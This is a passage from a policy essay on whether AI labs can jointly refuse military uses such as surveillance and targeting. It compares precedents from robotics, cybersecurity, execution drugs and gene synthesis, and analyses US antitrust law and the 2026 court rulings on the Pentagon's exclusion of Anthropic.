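The size of the penalty is also unsettled. On October 21, Vincent reported that 17 former officials had asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, which they said would "threaten all defense contractors". TechNet and the other trade associations predicted that technology companies would rethink whether selling to the government was worth the risk. The example leaves out the option of not selling to the government. A lab that never becomes a military supplier has less to lose from a blacklisting, though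 a ban as broad as Hegseth's first one would still cut it off from every customer that does business with the Pentagon.

The labs in the example also choose only once, whereas real contracts come up for renewal. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when companies interact repeatedly, because each can reward the others for cooperating and retaliate when they don't. Labs could build retaliation into a pledge by releasing every signatory as soon as one defects. If the others could also defect before the government awarded the money, the first defector would end up with 60 − *c* instead of 180 − *c*, so it would have no reason to defect, however small *c* is.

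Such a clause would work badly for secret contracts, which rivals may discover only after months, and for long contracts that the government awards all at once. It would also reduce each lab's commitment to a promise to its competitors not to sell a forbidden use before one of them does, and the people the red line was meant to protect could not rely on that.

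## What happened to joint refusals in other industries

The 2026 dispute did not test a joint commitment, but companies in other industries have tried to refuse the same use or the same customer. Some signed a common text, and others made separate decisions. The table compares five such attempts with the Global Network Initiative, which sets rules for responding to government demands and, unlike the others, has outside assessment.

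| Case | Who took part | What they refused | Governments covered? | Who checks | Who stayed outside | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot makers, 2022** | Six firms, jointly | Arming general-purpose robots or helping others to | Unclear | Each firm, "when possible" | Ghost Robotics; later Foundation | Armed robots from one signatory appeared in Chinese military footage |
| **Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2018** | 34 firms at first, later 162, jointly | Helping governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises" | Yes | Nobody outside the group | Apple, Amazon and Google in 2018 | Still in force; compliance unknown |
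| **Police facial recognition, 2020** | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, separately | Selling the technology to police, on differing terms | Mainly US police | Each firm | Clearview AI, NEC, Idemia | Police bought from others |
| **Execution drugs, from 2011** | More than 20 makers, separately | Supplying drugs for executions | Yes, prisons are the customer | Makers and distributors, through sales contracts | Compounding pharmacies | Delays, then new sources and methods |
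| **Gene synthesis, from 2009** | Five firms at first, jointly | Shipping dangerous DNA to customers they cannot verify | Yes, every customer | Each firm, under a shared protocol | Suppliers outside the consortium | Still in force; a test found large gaps |
| **Global Network Initiative, from 2008** | Google, Microsoft and Yahoo at first, jointly | No fixed use; members resist overbroad demands | Yes | Independent assessors | Facebook until 2013 | Still in force; secret demands escaped review |

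### Promises that nobody outside checks

In October 2022, six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and its Chinese competitor Unitree, signed an open letter titled *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They were reacting to people who had fixed weapons to commercial robots and publicized the results. The companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or "support others to do so", and to review customers' intended uses "when possible".

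The letter has no explicit exception for armies, but the signers added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defense. Nobody had the job of deciding whether that statement exempted military robots or only reassured the makers of tanks and missiles.

Unitree's robots later appeared with weapons on them. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and other business risks, describes a Chinese military video from April 2025 in which a robot with an automatic rifle on its back fires at a target. A close-up shows the logo of Unitree's Go2. That July, a vocational college in Chongqing posted footage of a military training exercise in which one Unitree robot carried a rifle and another launched a rocket.

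Unitree may still have kept its promise. It has said it does not sell to China's military, and it is unclear how the army got the robots. The Go2 costs $1,600, according to *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), so a buyer hardly needs the maker's cooperation. US Marines also tested a Unitree robot armed with a rocket launcher in November 2023.

The university sales are harder to excuse. Kharon found at least eight university customers with licenses for classified defense research and manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, said in December 2022 documents that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Even a cursory review of intended uses should have stopped the sale if Unitree saw those documents beforehand, but the company may never have known if a dealer handled it. The pledge required no records that would show whether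 Unitree knew, and since March 2025 Chinese rules have restricted what anyone may publish about the military. A RAND political scientist told Kharon that Unitree could not lawfully disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots.

The Pentagon has since put Unitree on its list of companies that it says support China's military, as Stan (2026) reported in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. The listing is an accusation by a rival government, but it shows that the pledge did little to protect the company's reputation. In 2026 Kharon also traced a link between Unitree and the maker of an armed "robot wolf". The link runs through a third company that works with both, so it is weak evidence about Unitree's own conduct.

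Other firms never signed the pledge. Ghost Robotics, of Philadelphia, exhibited a robot dog carrying a rifle in 2021. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, has a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid robot soldiers, but *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (Focal News, 2026) reports that federal records and experts contradict the company's claims about its contracts and deployments. Even if Foundation is exaggerating, it evidently sees the market that the signers gave up as worth boasting about.

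Boston Dynamics tried to turn the pledge into law, which is roughly what Tegmark wants AI labs to do. It testified for a Massachusetts bill that would ban making, selling or using armed robots, with criminal penalties. The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, and it was before a Senate committee in July 2026, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). But the bill would bind private customers while exempting federal defense activities, the National Guard and defense contractors working on federal contracts. California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024 because he thought it restricted the police too much.

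The Cybersecurity Tech Accord is the closest precedent for a joint and uniform red line because it deals with governments directly. The 34 technology companies that signed it in April 2018 promised that they would "not help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which led the effort, said the accord was partly an attempt to "create a floor" and prevent a "race to the bottom" in helping states with offensive operations. Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez quote him in a chapter of *Governing Cyberspace* (Broeders and van den Berg, 2020). Smith's reasoning resembles that of the open letter from Google and OpenAI staff.

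Signatories of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord disagreed about what they had signed. Gorwa and Peez found that some described it as a way to fight cybercrime, while one compared it to NATO's promise of collective defense. Only 40 of the 110 members in July 2019 had issued a press release about joining, and Facebook, Cisco and Oracle were among those that had not. Apple, Amazon and Google had not joined by June 2018, according to Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*, and by mid-2019 there were still no Chinese, Russian or Israeli members. In SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Tech Accord Comprises Fine Words With No Defined Deliverables*, a security executive called the first two commitments, including the one about governments, "BS".

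The Cybersecurity Tech Accord says its membership has grown to 162. Joining places little burden on a company, since the only check is a promise to "report publicly on our progress". The group publishes annual reports, but the signatories write them about their own initiatives, so the reports cannot reveal a secret arrangement between a signatory and an intelligence agency.

The promise came under pressure in 2026, when Trump administration officials were calling for more offensive action against hackers and CyberScoop reported renewed Republican interest in having companies help. In a statement on August 11, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord restated a "firm private sector 'no offense' principle" but accepted that governments may disrupt attackers with "lawfully bounded private-sector technical assistance".

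Strictly, the two positions are compatible, because a gang that extorts hospitals is not an innocent enterprise. But "innocent" is hard to apply, because the government asking for help has chosen the target and will say it is guilty, and the company usually can't check. The group's current summary of its principles is even vaguer. It commits members to "not knowingly undermining the security of the online environment" and doesn't mention governments, although the 2018 text remains on the site.

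### Refusals that the buyer got around

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies announced limits on police use of their facial recognition within four days. They acted separately and on different terms. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition at all. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely, but let groups that search for trafficked and missing children keep using it. Microsoft said it would not sell to US police departments until Congress passed a national law grounded in human rights.

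The police lost little when the three companies refused, because Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia kept selling facial recognition, which was a core business for them. The companies that refused had other products to sell, so they gave up little. The differing terms of their refusals also left room for later sales. In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, with facial matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 position. Read literally, it may have been, because that position covered general-purpose software and this system was built for one customer.

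The makers of execution drugs had a much greater effect. Hospira, the only American producer of the anesthetic sodium thiopental, abandoned it in January 2011 after Italian authorities demanded a guarantee that drugs made at its Italian plant would not reach executioners. Prisons switched to pentobarbital, made by the Danish company Lundbeck. That July, Lundbeck began distributing the drug through a single specialty pharmacy, reviewing orders and refusing those from prisons in states that carried out executions. Buyers had to sign a promise not to resell it.

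More than 20 American and European manufacturers had adopted restrictions by May 2016, when Pfizer imposed them on seven drugs. Pfizer required government buyers to certify that they would use the drugs only for patient care. This is a working example of a public body attesting to a supplier how it will use a product, in a case where the supplier could not inspect the buyer.

The manufacturers separately adopted similar contract terms, although Reprieve, a British campaign group, persistently pressed many of them and the European Union began to control exports of some of the drugs in December 2011. The most effective refusal in the table therefore had no joint text. Separate decisions also raise fewer antitrust problems than an agreement among competitors.

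States looked for ways around the limits. Texas bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. Several states made their suppliers' names secret, so manufacturers could no longer trace how prisons got their drugs. In 2017 the distributor McKesson sued Arkansas, alleging that prison officials had obtained a paralytic drug without disclosing what it was for, but the state's supreme court allowed its use. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025.

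Executions in the United States fell from 46 in 2010 to 11 in 2021, then rose to more than 40 in 2025. The manufacturers were responsible for only part of the fall. Drug shortages plainly stopped executions in some states for years, but juries were also imposing fewer death sentences, and the pandemic delayed executions in 2020 and 2021.

Some prisoners probably suffered more as a result. When Oklahoma could not get its usual anesthetic, it used midazolam, a sedative, and in April 2014 Clayton Lockett died 43 minutes after his execution began. Supporters of a red line for AI should worry about a similar effect. An army that cannot buy the best model for choosing targets may use a worse one and attack more people by mistake. This objection isn't decisive, since a supplier is not responsible for everything a determined customer does next, but labs should ask what the customer would use instead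 before they refuse.

### Checking orders and checking companies

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to an AI lab's. Most requests are harmless, a few could help someone build a dangerous virus, and both kinds arrive through the same ordering system. In 2009 five firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to a common protocol. Members compare each ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and verify who the customer is. Government laboratories go through the same screening as everyone else, but a customer with a legitimate purpose and the right permits can receive sequences that other customers cannot. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

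Outsiders can test this promise by placing an order. Researchers at MIT did so in 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, using simple tricks to disguise fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them. The screening may still deter or catch less skilled buyers, and the fragments were not a whole virus. But a shared protocol that had been in place for well over a decade evidently left a large gap, and the public could not have learned its size from the companies' assurances.

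The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has gone furthest in letting outsiders examine its member companies. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after American internet companies helped Chinese authorities censor and identify their users. The companies promise to protect free expression and privacy when a government demands data or the removal of content. They should ask for the legal basis of a demand, interpret the demand narrowly, and challenge it if it appears unlawful.

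An independent assessor reviews each company's policies and how it handled a selection of real cases. The assessor reports to a board that includes companies and the other groups, and the board decides whether the company is trying in good faith to follow the principles and is improving. As of 2020, assessors reviewed each company every two years. Gorwa and Peez contrast this with the Tech Accord, which has no public mechanism for governance or accountability and no members from outside industry.

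Two features of this design would suit AI labs. People other than competitors help judge each company, so competitors have less chance to excuse or punish one another. The assessor examines particular decisions as well as the written policy. A lab could show how it handled ten difficult customer requests, including any it had approved.

The good-faith standard is lenient, however. In the first full round of assessments, completed in January 2014, the board found all three founders compliant. Seven months earlier, Edward Snowden's leaks had begun to reveal how the National Security Agency obtained data from American internet companies, including those three. US secrecy law prevented the companies from telling the assessors about many of the government's demands for data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding member, had resigned from GNI in October 2013 because it no longer believed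 that the companies could speak freely about their own systems. This is the most discouraging precedent here for a lab with classified customers, because the assessors were independent and competent enough, but the law still kept them from reviewing the government demands that mattered most.

### What went with limits that worked

These promises are better judged by whether the customer was actually refused than by whether they have lasted, because most of them are still in force. The Tech Accord has lasted eight years, and outsiders still don't know whether its members keep it.

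Refusals seem to have worked best when sellers controlled resale. Drug makers restricted it in their distribution contracts, and states then had to search for years for execution drugs and pay for secrecy. Robot makers sold cheap machines with little control over who owned them next. The number of substitutes mattered too. Police departments had other suppliers of facial recognition from the start, whereas prisons had few approved drugs and took time to find compounders. Even with few substitutes and good contracts, though, determined states eventually obtained the drugs.

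The evidence for outside assessment is thin. GNI is the only case that had it, and the assessment produced better information about ordinary demands. We can't tell from one case whether it changed what the companies did. The gene synthesis test is a more direct reason to involve outsiders, because it exposed a failure that a company could then fix.

Nearly all the companies gave up little revenue, so small losses cannot explain why some limits worked better than others. Executions use tiny quantities of drugs that hospitals buy in bulk, and IBM was leaving a minor business. The table contains no example of competitors jointly giving up a large market. The customers also did not respond as the Pentagon did. States that lost access to Pfizer's drugs mostly looked for others and did not try to drive Pfizer out of their hospitals. These companies faced an easier choice than Anthropic did because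 they had less to lose by keeping their limits.

These six cases are also well known because something notable happened in them. Other joint refusals may have worked without anyone writing about them, or collapsed before anyone noticed. Counting the successes among these six therefore wouldn't show how likely a pledge by AI labs would be to hold.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug company can stop supplying executions without affecting any patient, because the prison's execution chamber is a separate buyer with one purpose. But a Pentagon office that builds profiles of Americans may use the same model, under the same contract, to translate documents and plan deliveries, so a lab has to separate the forbidden request from thousands of permitted ones. Gene synthesis is a better comparison because suppliers also have to separate forbidden orders from permitted ones, but they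 can check a defined sequence against a list, and no comparable list exists for questions that together amount to surveillance.

Misuse of a robot is also easier to see than misuse of an AI model. The rifle was on the robot's back, and the maker's logo was visible. A drug manufacturer can sometimes match a vial in an execution chamber to a batch, but Amodei could not tell what Claude had done before the strike on Minab.

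A lab sometimes has more control after a sale than companies in other industries do. Unitree cannot recall a robot that it sold through a dealer, but a lab that runs a model on its own servers can block a request or close an account. The lab gives up most of that control when it installs the model on a customer's classified network. Drug buyers also have to replace supplies that expire. Arkansas scheduled eight executions over eleven days in April 2017 because its supply of midazolam, a sedative used in lethal injections, was about to expire. An installed model does not expire like a drug, so the customer needs the lab again only when it wants a newer model.

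## What the law says about joint red lines and about punishing a lab for its own

In the United States, antitrust law may treat an agreement among competing labs to refuse a use as a conspiracy, and the government may be able to exclude a lab from defense work for refusing on its own. No court seems to have judged a joint pledge about how customers may use AI, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about engineers, dentists and defense attorneys.

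### When competitors agree to refuse a sale

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts apply it in one of two ways. A few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are illegal per se, so the companies lose once someone proves they agreed, whatever their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

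A plaintiff could call a joint red line an output restriction, even though it sets no price, because the labs agree to supply less than customers want. The plaintiff could also call it a group boycott, because the labs jointly refuse to deal except on their own terms. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to let the Pentagon use their models to build profiles of Americans from purchased data, for example, each would be withholding a lawful service that it might otherwise have competed to sell.

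In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. The case concerned a college sports association that limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court still applied the rule of reason, because colleges have to agree on some rules for college football to exist, but it struck down the limits. Labs could not easily argue for the rule of reason on the same ground, since each can sell its model without agreeing on anything with the others.

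*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a more serious obstacle. The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, and the society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court would not consider whether this was true. It called the defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this passage to AI safety.

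Labs could reply that the engineers suppressed price competition on all their work, whereas labs with a red line would still compete for everything except a few uses. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but the usual argument for making a red line joint is that without a pledge, competition will lead one of the labs to sell the forbidden use. That is close to saying that competition is the danger, so making a stronger case for a joint pledge also brings the labs closer to the engineers' argument.

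In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a group of lawyers' boycott of a government for higher pay was illegal per se. About 100 private lawyers handled most of the criminal cases in which the District of Columbia paid for a poor defendant's lawyer. The District paid $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work. In September 1983 the lawyers stopped taking new cases until it paid more, and within about two weeks it raised the rate to $35. The lawyers said the boycott was a political protest that would also help their clients. The Court held that they could lobby the District together and publicize their cause, but could not agree to withhold their services.

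The Court distinguished the lawyers' boycott from the one in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which Black residents of a Mississippi county boycotted white merchants to demand equal rights. Those residents were not competitors seeking a better price for themselves. Labs with a joint red line would fall somewhere between the two groups, because they would be competing sellers, like the lawyers, but would be giving up revenue rather than demanding more.

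*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is probably the closest precedent. A group of dentists had agreed not to send X-rays that insurers wanted for checking whether treatment was necessary. They still treated insured patients and refused only this request, much as labs with a joint red line would keep selling their models for other uses. The dentists argued that insurers would make bad decisions from X-rays alone. The Supreme Court declined to call the refusal illegal per se, saying that courts should not extend that label to every boycott. It still ruled against the dentists, because the insurers were entitled to decide for themselves what information they needed. The Department of War would make the same argument against labs that jointly refused to let it use their models for choosing targets because they thought the models too unreliable.

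A court would probably judge a joint red line under the rule of reason, and the labs could still lose. Joint refusal is supposed to strengthen the labs' bargaining position by leaving the Department with no comparable supplier, but an antitrust plaintiff could use that same fact as evidence of market power. The labs also could not count on moral reasons to outweigh the harm to competition. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court noted that it had regularly refused antitrust exemptions to litigants who argued that their restraints of trade served important social aims.

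### Who would sue

The federal government would be both the customer the labs had refused and the prosecutor, and it can also sue as a buyer for three times its losses. In the trial lawyers' case, the city's officials did not much mind the higher rate. The administrative judge who first heard the case wanted to dismiss it because no harm had been done, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued it anyway. A Department that had just called a lab arrogant would be far less forgiving than the city was.

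Private companies and states can sue too. In August 2024 X, Elon Musk's social network, sued an advertising industry alliance for an alleged illegal boycott. The alliance had set common standards for where its members' advertisements could appear, and it closed within days, before any court had ruled. X has since merged with xAI, the lab that seemed least likely to join a pledge in February. In November 2024 Texas and other states sued three large asset managers, alleging that they had used their shareholdings and climate pledges to reduce coal production. The Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states' legal theory in May 2025.

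A lab's lawyers would have to plan for these suits, however weak or strong they are. According to Felstead, a lab could face years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who need not follow the federal agencies' lead.

### How the risk grows with the commitment

Felstead assessed the legal risk of several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pausing AI development. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until everyone has fixed the problem. Felstead sees little legal concern if each lab decides for itself, more if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and a high risk of per se treatment if the labs formally agree. The order should be the same for usage limits, with a common written standard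 riskier than separate statements but less risky than a shared auditor.

| Form of commitment | What a plaintiff could use as evidence | Risk | What a lab learns about its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate public statements** | Similar words at a similar time, which do not prove an agreement | Low | What they say today |
| **A common standard each lab adopts alone** | The meetings at which competitors wrote it | Low to moderate | That they have accepted the same wording |
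| **Separate contracts with a shared auditor** | Matching contracts, especially if one lab's duties depend on another's conduct | Moderate | Whether they kept the rule |
| **A binding mutual agreement** | The signed text | High, though probably less than for a pause | That they owe it a promise |

A court could infer an agreement even if labs state their red lines separately. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a theater chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked each to impose certain terms on rival theaters. They substantially complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them without direct evidence that they had discussed it. A plaintiff could compare this with the employees' open letter to the leaders of Google and OpenAI. The comparison is weak, because the writers were not customers and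 each lab had its own reasons to refuse, such as its reputation. But courts look for conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. A lab's conduct fits that description if it holds a red line only because it expects the others to hold theirs, as in an assurance game.

A lab can lower the antitrust risk by giving its own reasons for a limit and promising to keep it whatever other labs do. Saying "We will refuse if our competitors do" is much riskier, because the FTC can treat an invitation to collude as unlawful even if nobody accepts. Anthropic made a similar statement in an essay about pausing development, saying it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so". No enforcer is known to have objected, and a public offer to discuss safety is very different from a secret offer to fix prices, but lawyers at the other labs might advise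 against responding.

### Does an effective pledge incriminate itself?

Felstead points out that commitment, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection would make an agreement to pause work, but would also establish the existence and terms of a possibly illegal agreement. A vague agreement would be safer in court but nearly useless.

The paradox applies only partly to usage limits. A lab that refuses a use alone still keeps its own model out of that use, while a lab that pauses alone falls behind its rivals and changes little. Labs that pause must also tell one another when a model fails a test. Labs with red lines need not exchange anything, because each can publish its own and an auditor can report publicly on each lab separately. Red lines would also reduce output less than a pause, because the labs would keep releasing models and selling them for nearly every purpose.

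But it applies fully to the terms that would keep a pledge intact under pressure from a large customer. If one lab's defection releases every signatory, each lab's promise depends on the others. If all the labs must follow one lab's ruling on a doubtful request, they are deciding together whom to serve. An agreement on when to stop supplying a customer that won't let anyone check its use is the part of the scheme closest to a classic boycott.

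The labs could soften these terms, though this would weaken the agreement. The auditor could publish its opinion on doubtful requests and leave each lab to decide whether to follow it, and each lab could decide alone when to stop supplying a customer. A lab could also make its own red line expensive to drop without promising anything to a rival. It could write the line into its corporate charter, or advertise it to consumers, in which case the FTC might treat a secret breach as deception. These steps raise the cost of dropping the line, which was the crucial number in the invented contract, but they don't assure a lab that its rivals will do the same.

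The legal risk also depends on which use the labs refuse. A joint refusal to help build biological weapons restrains hardly any lawful trade. The two disputed red lines would forbid some things that the law allows, which is why they matter and also why a court would object to a joint pledge. If Congress banned those uses, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

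### Guidance, exemptions and Europe

For more than two decades, federal guidelines on collaborations among competitors described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked for protection for AI labs that cooperate on safety. The agencies had issued no guidance by late June, when Felstead wrote about the inquiry, and it is unclear whether they had issued any by December. Even favorable guidance would not bind courts or state attorneys general.

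Labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review, a letter stating whether it would challenge a specific plan. If the plan were a pledge aimed partly at the Pentagon, they would be asking one department for permission to refuse another. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge certain joint ventures under the rule of reason and limits the damages they can owe, but Felstead notes that it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead wants Congress to amend it to allow restrictions tied to specific dangers, such as a newly found vulnerability in a model. A limit on autonomous weapons might qualify while models remain unreliable, but a limit on surveillance would not, because it does not depend on a fault in the model.

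The labs can already lobby together fairly safely, because the antitrust laws generally do not apply to joint lobbying by competitors. They could ask Congress to ban both uses, with agreed wording and a shared budget. The trial lawyers violated the antitrust laws because they went beyond lobbying and stopped work until they got what they asked for.

A pledge would have a somewhat better chance under European law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines count respect for human rights as part of sustainability, and treat open, voluntary sustainability standards leniently if they meet certain conditions.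 Under the guidelines, competitors may also agree to obey a precise prohibition in a binding treaty, but there is no such treaty on autonomous weapons. A limit on surveillance would be hard to fit within the exemption, because the benefit has to reach consumers in the market concerned, and when an interior ministry buys a model to watch people, the consumer is the ministry rather than the people being watched.

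### Two laws, two readings of "supply chain risk"

A lab that acts alone avoids these problems but may be punished by its customer. The Department of War excluded Anthropic under two similarly worded statutes. Section 3252 of the defense procurement code, the older of the two, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of the federal procurement code covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use.

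Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California held in the August 27 order, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition. Congress had passed that law in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems, and the Department's own 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The Department also conceded that it had made procedural errors.

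On September 25 two of the three appeals court judges read the newer law much more broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither word required a bad motive. What counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". (CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.)

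In the majority opinion, listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. He added that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Department unsure that the model would "perform as needed and intended".

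Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Department considers unreasonable.

The dissent has the better reading of the sentence as a whole. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and a restriction printed in a contract is disclosed, unlike a hidden defect. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the law's legislative history weighs against the majority's dictionary definitions. The majority is right that Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and that a model's refusal can harm an army whatever the reason for it. The judges themselves had called the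 question of what counts as a supply chain risk "novel and difficult" in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

The majority's reading may fit OpenAI better than Anthropic, because OpenAI says that its own safety software can block the Department's requests. If controlling a product to deny some of its functions is enough, that software qualifies. The Department accepted the software in a contract and has no reason to object now, but under this reading the statute would not protect OpenAI if the Department became dissatisfied.

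### Did the Department punish speech or a refusal?

The courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, specifically about whether Anthropic's public advocacy had caused the government's measures. Both held that the advocacy was protected speech and that the measures were serious enough to count as retaliation if the speech had caused them.

In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas concluded from the timeline that the Department must have acted because Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department gave it a contract anyway. Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and the Department kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic refused the term. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post was full of insults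 but said that it, too, was mainly about the refusal.

Lin used the same method and reached the opposite result. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Department granted the company a high security clearance and praised its work. The private negotiations stayed polite. The Department's records contain no mention of a supply chain risk before the disagreement became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement.

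The timing does not settle this, because Anthropic gave its final refusal and its public criticism in the same document on February 26. The other evidence is mixed. The Department had demanded the new term since the autumn and made it general policy in January, so it had come to object more strongly to the restrictions before the press coverage grew. But Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" as one reason the risk had risen. The government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the terms of its contract. She took this as a concession that signing would not have protected the company. If so, its refusal to sign was probably not the whole problem.

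The judges also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors, as well as the formal designation. She found nothing in section 3252 that allowed such a ban, and thought it made sense only as a public example to others. The appeals court reviewed an exclusion limited to the Department's own supply chain. Hegseth's post could have been retaliation even if the narrower exclusion was not, though Anthropic maintains both had the same motive.

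The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, partly because the company could easily have corrected the Department's mistaken belief that Anthropic had access to deployed models. Under section 4713, an agency may act before giving notice if it finds an urgent national security interest. The majority concluded that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

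### What each ruling means for a public promise

Neither court gave a lab the right to keep a customer, and Lin's earlier injunction had expressly allowed the Department to move to other suppliers. The rulings differ on what else the Department may do.

| What the lab does | Under Lin's reasoning | Under the appeals court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Criticizes military uses of AI but signs the contract** | The Department may not punish the criticism | The same |
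| **Refuses a term in private** | The Department may buy elsewhere; calling the lab an adversary would probably still be unlawful | The Department may buy elsewhere, and may exclude the lab if it finds a risk |
| **Refuses and explains why in public** | The Department may buy elsewhere but may not punish the explanation | As for a private refusal, unless the lab can prove that the explanation caused the exclusion |

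Under Lin's reasoning, publicity gives a red line some legal protection. She counted even Anthropic's private explanations to the Department as protected speech, but a lab that says nothing in public will struggle to show that the government retaliated against its speech. Under the appeals court's reasoning, publicity makes no difference, because the refusal itself is the ground for exclusion. A long-standing public commitment may even weaken a later retaliation claim, because a government that tolerated the lab's opinions for years can argue, as Katsas did, that something else must have changed.

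The government can often choose which of these views applies. Only the D.C. Circuit may review an exclusion under section 4713, and the challenge must be filed within 60 days. A department that wants to exclude a lab for its terms would therefore have good reason to use that statute, and Lin's ruling would then offer little more than a persuasive argument. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) pointed out in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, before the September decision, that her judgment left one designation standing.

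That may change if the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In the other case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Supreme Court could eventually have to settle the disagreement.

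As applied to a joint commitment, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning closely resembles that of the trial lawyers' case. In both, the speakers could say what they liked, alone or together, but the First Amendment did not protect their refusal to supply a government on its terms. Labs can therefore safely publish a joint statement of principle. Turning that statement into contract terms creates legal risk, and the risk is greatest if the labs agree with each other to do so.

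### Compelling a lab to supply

Exclusion would work poorly against a joint refusal, because the Department can't get the AI it needs by excluding every lab that makes it. Section 4713 also requires the Department to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. If only one lab refused, the government could argue about that requirement while buying from the others, but if every leading lab refused, it would want to force one of them to sell.

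Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Among other things, the act can require a company to perform defense contracts ahead of its other work, and willful refusal is a crime. On February 27 Trump warned Anthropic to help during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences", without naming a statute. The government never used the act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it applies to usage limits. Lin treated Hegseth's threat as evidence about motive because, as Amodei had pointed out, it contradicted the claim that Claude was a danger. The government could answer that a product may be both vital and unreliable, but that does not explain why the Department would have forced itself to depend on a supplier it thought might sabotage its software.

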